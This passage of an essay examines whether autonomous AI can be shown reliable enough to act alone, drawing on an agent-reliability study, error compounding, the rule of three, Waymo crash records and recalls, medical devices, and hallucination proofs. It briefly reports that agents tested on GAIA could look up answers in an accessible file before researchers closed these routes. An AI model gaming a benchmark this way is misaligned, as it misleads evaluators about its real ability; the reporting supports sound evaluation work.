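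Correcting the premise does not show that generative AI is reliable enough to act alone. A heparin system that always gave the same answer to the same input could be wrong every time, and a hospital ward rarely produces the same input twice. It matters more whether a small change in the input, such as a reworded instruction or a shadow across the road, greatly changes what the system does. Cummings acknowledges that her chart could use estimates of uncertainty instead of non-determinism, and her argument would be better if it did.

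A few months later, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) prefers rigorous testing and governance to outright bans. Her position has softened less than it seems, because this paper covers all kinds of AI. Cummings thinks a ban on AI in weapons would be impractical because home devices and commercial aircraft use the same technology. She still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, although her evidence is no newer than in the earlier paper. She also says GPT-4 achieves at best 53 per cent accuracy in spatial reasoning, but the earlier paper gave a figure of 53.3 per cent for image generators such as DALL-E.

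The newer evidence in this paper concerns self-driving cars. Cummings sorts their crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds:

| Kind of crash | Share | Had designers anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind, possibly because it braked for an object that was not there | 50% | No |
| The car copes badly with something unexpected that another road user does | 33% | No |
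| The car fails to detect an object | 10% | Yes |
| The car detects everything correctly but plans badly | 7% | Yes |

In one of the unexpected events, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Cummings concludes that a simulation can miss failures that nobody has thought of, so countries that want AI in weapons must build physical test ranges. Such ranges would also address a problem she raised in the earlier paper, that generative AI is too unreliable to deploy but cannot mature without exposure to the real world.

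The table is good evidence that designers can fail to foresee the most common kinds of crash, but weaker evidence that the cars are unreliable. Cummings contrasts the 50 per cent with a figure of about 30 per cent for human drivers, but both figures are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have ten crashes and self-driving cars have six, and that each group is hit from behind three times. The share of crashes from behind is then 30 per cent for human drivers and 50 per cent for self-driving cars, although both were hit from behind equally often.

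### How agents perform when they repeat a task

Cummings wants errors that people can predict. Rabanser and colleagues tested how predictable current AI agents' errors are, as part of a wider study of reliability. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after leaving out 24 that contained errors.

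Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. After a task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. From all this they calculated twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
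| Robustness | How well performance holds up under faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether confidence matches the success rate), discrimination (whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent got right), and a score that combines them | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
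| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The outcome metric is the consistency score (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five (*p* = 0.8) scores 0.36. The formula in an earlier version of the paper gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, explains the correction. The researchers also found that agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers, for instance in a file they could access, and blocked these ways of cheating before the final tests.

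In the tracker, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and bears little relation to their consistency. An agent with 66.5 per cent accuracy and one with 27.6 per cent have the same outcome consistency score, 0.69. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

The discrimination scores matter most for Cummings's condition. They range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is what an agent would get by stating its confidence at random. The most accurate agent tied for the lowest score, 0.54, which means that when it got one task right and another wrong, it was more confident about the right one only slightly more than half the time. A hospital could not use that confidence to decide which of the agent's doses a nurse should check.

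The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8, or later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers tried only one set of supporting software on each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations. Neither benchmark involves medicine or weapons, so the scores can't show whether any system reaches the R that a hospital or an army would set.

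The results undermine the assumption that an agent that performs well on average is consistent enough to work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person catches its mistakes, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### How errors compound over a long task

An agent that acts alone often takes many steps, and a small error rate at each step can become a large one for the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one step does not change the chances of another, then the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. For a task of 70 steps, each with a 0.99 probability of success, that is about 0.5.

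A heparin system that resets the pump every hour makes 70 decisions in about three days. If it gets 99 per cent of them right, only about half of the patients will go three days without a wrong dose. For 99 per cent of patients to avoid one, the system could make no more than about one error in 7,000 decisions.

This result can change if errors are not independent. If the system gets every dose wrong for the 1 per cent of patients with a rare condition and every dose right for everyone else, it is still right in 99 per cent of decisions. But 99 per cent of patients now get through without an error, while the others each receive 70 wrong doses. One mistake can also cause others. If the system records a patient's weight wrongly in the first hour, every later dose may be wrong too. This makes the harm worse, but it does not reduce the number of patients who get through without an error, since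 this patient has already had one.

The calculation also counts a task as failed after a single error, even if the agent corrects it. If blood tests allow the system to correct nine out of ten wrong rates before they cause harm, only one decision in 1,000 leads to harm, and about 93 per cent of patients get through safely. Without such tests, an agent would have to detect its own mistakes. Cummings cites researchers who think generative AI cannot check its own work and others who think it can. The low discrimination scores suggest that many agents are bad at detecting their own mistakes.

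METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their performance on tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is shorter. If a model made errors at a constant rate throughout every task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

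METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour, which is its 50 per cent horizon, and that its 80 per cent horizon was about 15 minutes. A constant error rate would make the second figure about a third of the first, but it was a quarter, which suggests that the model failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. By May 2026 METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that its tasks can reliably measure. With a constant error rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks, but it would complete 99 per cent only of tasks that take about 14 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so none of these times would carry over to a hospital ward.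 But where errors can kill, a 50 per cent horizon can greatly overstate the length of task that anyone should leave to a model.

### Whether rising reliability answers the objection

One reply to the doctor is that reliability is rising, so an objection based on today's systems will soon be out of date. There is evidence for this. Models with longer time horizons generally fail less often on tasks of any given length. Rabanser and colleagues also found better calibration and fewer violations in recent models.

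Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability lags behind accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that making models more capable may not be enough to make them reliable, and that developers need to work on reliability directly.

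The size of the lag depends partly on the scale. The agents at the bottom and top of the tracker have overall reliability scores of 0.69 and 0.87, which seem close together beside their accuracies of 16.7 and 74.6 per cent. But the top agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58 per cent smaller than the bottom agent's in reliability, and 70 per cent smaller in accuracy. By that measure the difference between reliability and accuracy is modest. (This compares agents with one another, not older models with newer ones.)

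Rabanser and colleagues also designed their reliability score to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that used to fail most tasks and now completes most of them may score no better for consistency. A hospital would rightly call that agent more reliable in the ordinary sense, because it does what it is meant to do more often.

The doctor cares most about severe errors, so the safety metrics are more relevant. The least compliant agent on the tracker followed the rules in 67 per cent of tasks and the most compliant in 99 per cent, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Still, if violations are independent, an agent that follows the rules in 99 per cent of tasks has about an even chance of breaking a rule at least once in 70 tasks.

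Even rapid improvement would not refute the doctor, who says only that the system is not reliable enough yet. But it would make a permanent ban hard to justify on this ground, and it would give the hospital a reason to test each new version against the doctor's maximum error rate. If a version met that standard, the doctor would have to let it run the pump or find another objection. But if the maximum is one tenfold overdose in a million doses, the hospital cannot find out whether a version meets it by running a few hundred tasks five times each.

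## Whether rare failures can be ruled out before deployment

A hospital that tolerates one tenfold overdose in a million doses has to check that its heparin system stays within that limit. But a failure this rare will almost never appear in a trial of ordinary size.

Some opponents of full autonomy argue that nobody should let a machine act alone in a critical domain without good evidence that its catastrophic failures are rare enough. In such domains that means extremely rare, and the evidence would take more testing than anyone can do before deployment. They can therefore object even to a system that is in fact safe enough, because nobody could show that it was.

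### The rule of three

Suppose each dose has the same probability *p* of being a tenfold overdose, whatever happened on earlier doses. The probability that *n* doses include no overdose is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the hospital sees no overdose in *n* doses, it can by convention rule out any *p* that would have given that result a probability below 5 per cent. The highest *p* it can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

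Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support a limit of one in a million, the hospital needs three million doses without a tenfold overdose. A ward with 20 pumps, each reset every hour, gives 480 doses a day and would need 17 years. A thousand such wards could do it in a week if they all ran the same software on similar patients.

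The 95 per cent means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the system is safe. A system below the limit can still fail the test. One whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of giving three million doses without an overdose, and one at a tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. If a single overdose occurs, the hospital needs about 4.7 million doses in all, rather than three million, to support the same claim.

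For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log them. Such a strict target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

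In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95 per cent confidence.

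| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20 per cent of the true one, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

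A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving before release that their cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers do. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, rather than keeping the cars off the road. The distances in the table differ by a factor of thousands, so anyone who claims that a car can't be shown to be safe has to specify which harm they mean.

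### Attempts to avoid the long test

Engineers have looked for ways to support a claim of a very low failure rate without running so many trials. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the main methods for NASA and found that each fails or depends on an assumption nobody can test.

One approach is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers find and fix. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs at first and on fewer than one in 1,000 after programmers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would reduce the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. But each remaining bug would cause failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

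Another approach is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority's answer, it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the errors are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even among teams that never speak to one another because some inputs are harder than others and tend to cause errors in every version. A hospital that has a second language model check the first one's doses can expect the two to share errors as well, probably more often if both models learned from similar text.

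Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that make decisions slowly and can be tested quickly. An aircraft's flight controls take in at least ten inputs a second, so one flight involves hundreds of thousands of inputs. The heparin system makes one decision an hour for each pump. If a simulation can run a decision in a tenth of a second, simulating three million doses takes three and a half days. Someone would have to judge each answer, but a second program can easily detect a tenfold error. It is harder to make the simulated patients resemble real ones, including those with combinations of illness and drugs that nobody has thought of. For a narrow task like this, simulation could at least rule out many ways of failing before the system treats anyone.

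Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. They show that an observer with no prior view of a program, who has seen it run for *t₀* hours without failure, should assign a probability of *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) to it running for another *t* hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a probability of one half for another thousand, but only about one in 1,000 for another million.

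An observer who wants to be confident of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must therefore have been confident already. That confidence might come from the developer's record. But if all ten earlier products met their targets, and the observer again began with no opinion, the formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 probability of meeting its target, which leaves a considerable chance that it falls short. A mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all these kinds of evidence raises confidence only slightly.

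These results concern conventional software, which airliners have used for decades. As Littlewood and Strigini describe, the guidelines for certifying it require good engineering practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors, because nobody could measure whether a program met such a limit. A rule that machines must stay out of use until statistics prove them safe would ground those airliners. An opponent of autonomous AI can reply that aircraft engineers have other reasons for trust, such as simple designs, small changes from one model to the next, and backups that work in a different way. Engineers can also inspect a conventional program line by line, which they can't usefully do with a large neural network. This reply seems right to me, but it depends on how people build a system, so the objection is no longer only about statistics.

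Designers can also make safety depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Similarly, if a pump physically cannot run at ten times the normal rate, the hospital does not have to show that the software never commands that rate.

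### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. The engineer Lorenzo Strigini made this point about the RAND calculation in a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In practice both change, as they have recently at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities.

Distribution shift is the most familiar problem. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles on city streets, but that record gave little indication of how they would behave at a freeway lane closed for construction. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which one drove into a closed freeway work zone, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). In November California barred its cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide,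 according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Software updates cause a different problem, because the old record comes from an earlier version of the software. In 2025 Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses, and in Austin one moved off while a student was still crossing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company said its engineers had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses, so a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. The recall covered software released from 20 August until early November.

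Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that an update completed on 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The following year, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

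Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so an engineer can't assume that a repaired program is at least as reliable as it was before. Applied strictly, this would mean restarting the count after every update, which is excessive for a small change to one function that probably leaves most behaviour as it was. But there is no accepted way to measure how much of the old evidence still applies. The problem is harder for neural networks, because retraining a network on one situation can change what it does in others.

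Third, every copy of a system shares its faults. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Human drivers may not all misjudge the same floodwater, but a storm over a city could cause many identical cars to make the same mistake.

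Shared faults also reduce how much can be learned from a large fleet. The heparin system might run on a thousand wards and give three million correct doses in a week, then set every pump wrongly on 29 February because of an error in how it handles dates. The earlier doses would not have tested for that fault, because none were given on 29 February. If an event happens once a year and affects all copies together, a thousand wards running for a year provide only one year of evidence about it. However, a company can also correct every copy at once, as Waymo did with an interim update for flooded roads, whereas a lesson learned by one driver does little for the others.

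### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the best test of the argument because its cars have driven far enough for the harm they cause to be measured. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles driven without a human driver in the car or at remote controls. It found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the company's researchers extended the comparison in 2025 to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. This peer-reviewed study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

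Waymo has since published figures through June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles in five urban areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The next table converts the published rates and differences into counts. Its confidence intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

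| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |

Chance clearly can't explain these differences, so any serious doubt has to concern the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports in the places where its cars drive, and adjusts it for location and road type. It also raises the human figure to allow for unreported injury crashes, with a correction of 32 per cent according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out freeways, does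 not match the time of day, and comes from areas with almost no snow. The record therefore doesn't cover driving in a Minnesota winter or on the freeways where the cars entered work zones.

Critics also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), addresses part of this objection. It found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, so the newness of the cars evidently explains little of the difference.

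Researchers outside the company have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', according to Clubic. That difference is small and may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a reduction in one city will appear in another. The institute's president also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

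Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong, but these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With even one death over that distance, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles. The American average was about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That average covers all kinds of road, so the comparison is rough, but Waymo's cars could still be involved in more deaths per mile than human drivers.

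The large fall in serious injuries makes that unlikely. Most crash deaths happen in the same sorts of collision that cause serious injuries, so a car that prevents the injuries should usually prevent the deaths too. This inference is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without first causing lesser injuries. It is also a poor guide to a fault shared by all the cars if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred.

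Waymo also employs remote staff who can give guidance when a car's software can't interpret a scene. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. In a collision that develops within a second or two, no remote worker could intervene in time, so the car has full autonomy over braking and steering. But staff may have prevented some crashes by helping cars out of confusing situations earlier, so Waymo's safety record depends on both the cars and the staff. A company that ran the same software without the staff could not rely on that record.

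Waymo's record refutes the claim that nobody could ever show a self-driving car to be safer than people on any important measure, but not the claim that nobody could show this before deployment. Waymo collected most of the evidence on public streets, while paying passengers and other people there bore the risk.

### An eye test and an implanted device

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and regular examinations allow doctors to treat the damage before it causes blindness. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina and indicates whether a primary-care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a doctor reviewing the images first. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Artificial intelligence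 in retinal care*.

The authorisation rested on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no history of the eye disease. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without the software and found more than mild disease in 198 patients.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Threshold set in advance |
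|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | none given |

The sensitivity result passed its threshold, though its confidence interval extends below 85 per cent. The system misses about one in eight patients with the disease. A heparin pump that made dangerous errors at that rate would be intolerable, but the clinic can accept this rate from the system because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients should be examined every year, and many would otherwise not be examined at all. A wrong referral leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. Because such a high error rate is tolerable, a few hundred patients were enough to measure it.

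Repeated examinations protect patients less than they might seem to. Software that misses disease in an eye one year may well miss it the next, much as several programs can fail on the same hard input. The chance of missing the same disease three years in a row may therefore be higher than the 0.2 per cent or so expected if misses were independent. The clinic may not notice these misses, since nobody checks the patients it sends home. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback.

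The company ran a new study when it changed the system. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes tests in 2023, at eight primary-care sites, of a version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. A developer can deal with distribution shift this way when a trial needs only hundreds of patients, but could not if each new version required three billion hours.

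An implanted defibrillator acts alone because there is no time to ask a doctor. It gives an electric shock when it detects a heart rhythm that could kill, and a patient in such a rhythm may lose consciousness within seconds and die within minutes. Conventional devices apply fixed rules about the speed and pattern of the heartbeat, with limits that a doctor sets for each patient, and do not learn from data. They sometimes give unnecessary shocks, which are painful and can be dangerous, and their components sometimes break. Doctors still implant them because randomised trials have shown that they prolong life in some groups of high-risk patients.

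These machines have little technology in common, but each has a narrow task. The eye test is used to answer one question about one kind of photograph, and the defibrillator determines whether a shock is needed. Driving is a far broader task, though Waymo narrows it by choosing which cities and roads its cars use. Its worst publicised faults have appeared near the limits of that selection.

People also find out fairly often whether the machine was right. Waymo learns of a crash almost at once, and a defibrillator stores a recording of each episode for a doctor to review. Feedback is weakest for the eye test, because a missed case may stay hidden for a year or more.

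Finally, each can be compared with a measurable benchmark: the crash rate of human drivers, an expert's grading of the same eye, or the survival of similar patients without the device. The heparin system would do well on all these counts, because its task is narrow, blood tests soon show the effect of a dose, and the hospital can count the errors its staff make. A nurse whose only objection is that nobody could show the system to be safe therefore has a weaker case than someone who makes the same objection to a battlefield weapon.

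### "Better than a human" or a fixed limit

Whether anyone can show that a system is safe enough depends on the standard used. One standard is that the system should do less harm than the people who would otherwise do the job. Another, used in aviation, is that harm should stay below a fixed limit, whoever or whatever is in control.

The human standard avoids excluding systems that are imperfect but safer than people. Littlewood and Strigini observe that surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. A fixed limit strict enough to exclude that robot would leave them worse off. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars released sooner might improve sooner, and so save more lives overall. It also warns that a crash by an immature car could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry.

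But "a human" could mean a sober driver in a new car or the average driver, with drunk drivers included. On the ward, it could mean the best pharmacist or the tired night staff. The average also changes over time, so a car that beat the average driver in one year might not do so in another. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The 2022 rate was higher than the 2013 rate.

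An average can also hide who bears the risk. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, yet for months they drove past school buses that had their lights flashing. Regulators asked whether the company had fixed the fault, rather than weighing it against the overall record. In effect, they applied a separate minimum standard to one dangerous situation. This seems sensible, because a parent at a bus stop gains little from fewer collisions at intersections elsewhere, and the company could correct the fault without giving up the other benefits.

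A fixed limit becomes more important when one failure can harm many people at once. A tired nurse can overdose a few patients in a night, but a faulty update could overdose patients in a thousand hospitals. The human error rate is no guide to a disaster that no single human could cause. A hospital could therefore require that the heparin system make fewer ordinary errors than the staff, and also that it be protected against simultaneous failure, for example by releasing each update to a few wards first. The hospital could test the first requirement by counting errors, but would have to rely on engineering and judgement for the second, because simultaneous failures should be too rare to count.

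### Why weapons and nuclear command are different

Weapons provide little of the evidence that made it possible to assess the other cases. An army may use a weapon intensively for a few weeks and then not at all, and the next war will have different terrain, equipment and tactics. Opponents also study the system and deliberately cause distribution shift to deceive it. Feedback is poor because people may never establish who died in a strike or, as with the Iraqi factory that American aircraft bombed in 1991, whether the target was legitimate. Armies rarely publish how often their soldiers make such mistakes, so there is no reliable human error rate for comparison.

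Test ranges can supply some of the missing evidence, especially for narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles, but they supply much less for tasks such as judging whether a person in a village is a fighter. Military designers may also accept more risk from the machine itself. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from an enemy requires sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

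Nuclear command is the extreme case. Butler and Finelli included the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses in which a software error could be catastrophic. No nuclear power has ever come under nuclear attack, so the decision to launch in response has never been tested in practice. Engineers could test a system on millions of simulated warnings, but they would have to invent the attacks and could not check them against a real one.

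The human record is no better as a benchmark. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and nobody has launched one at another country by mistake. By the rule of three, 77 years without a mistaken launch show only that the chance of one is below about 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, a mistaken launch would be more likely than not within two decades. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that, and it spans several generations of equipment and staff. Someone who proposed an automated launch system could not show from experience that it was safer than the people it replaced. They also could not put it into service to collect the data, as Waymo did, because the first failure might kill millions.

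## Mathematical proofs that errors cannot be eliminated

Testing may be unable to show that a system's worst errors are rare enough. Some researchers instead try to prove that language models, or even all computer programs, must make errors. Cummings relies on such proofs when she says that nobody can eliminate hallucinations. If such a proof applied to the heparin system, the nurse could say that the system would eventually go wrong, whatever its record. But the proofs make different assumptions about the system and count different things as errors, so the nurse would have to compare each proof with what the pump does.

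### A diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and always finishes with an answer. They assume that every string has one correct answer and that some program could compute all of these answers, which they call the ground truth. In their sense, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one string wrong however long it trains on examples of the ground truth. Their main theorem is that every computable model hallucinates on some ground truth.

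The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. Suppose three heparin systems read patients' charts and answer "raise" or "lower" for each. Reversing each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold, gives a ground truth that each system gets wrong at least once.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | **raise** | lower | raise |
| System B | raise | **raise** | lower |
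| System C | lower | lower | **lower** |
| Ground truth | lower | lower | raise |

System A is wrong about patient 1, B about patient 2 and C about patient 3. Xu and colleagues extend the table to infinitely many rows and columns, with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each input string. They can also choose the correct answer for each string to differ from every answer in its column from the top row down to the diagonal, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many strings. Telling a model to check its own work does not eliminate the errors, because the model and its checking together are another computable function, which has its own row.

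The proof depends on choosing the ground truth after seeing the systems' answers. Real patients do not need whatever dose the software failed to choose. The theorem establishes that every system has some ground truth that defeats it, but not that some ground truth defeats every system. In this setting that would be false, because the ground truth is computable and the program that computes it makes no errors. A fourth heparin system that answered "lower, lower, raise" would be right about every patient in the table. (Whether anyone could find such a program for real patients is a separate question.)

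Xu and colleagues also name some tasks that existing models fail at and that don't depend on a contrived ground truth. One is to list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a quadrillion for *n* = 50, so no model could finish it in a reasonable time. Hospitals have little use for such a list, so the theorem is a much weaker objection to a model with a fixed, narrow job than to one that people expect to answer any question.

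### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that most language models give every possible string some probability. Such a model is certain to produce a false string eventually, but this matters little if the probability is tiny. Their theorem gives a minimum rate of hallucination for what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

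Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20 per cent of further statements like these would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

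A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match, on average, how often statements occur in real text. Such a model has to reserve at least about 20 per cent of its probability for birthdays it has not seen. It has no way of knowing which of these are true, and for each person 364 dates out of 365 are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms,

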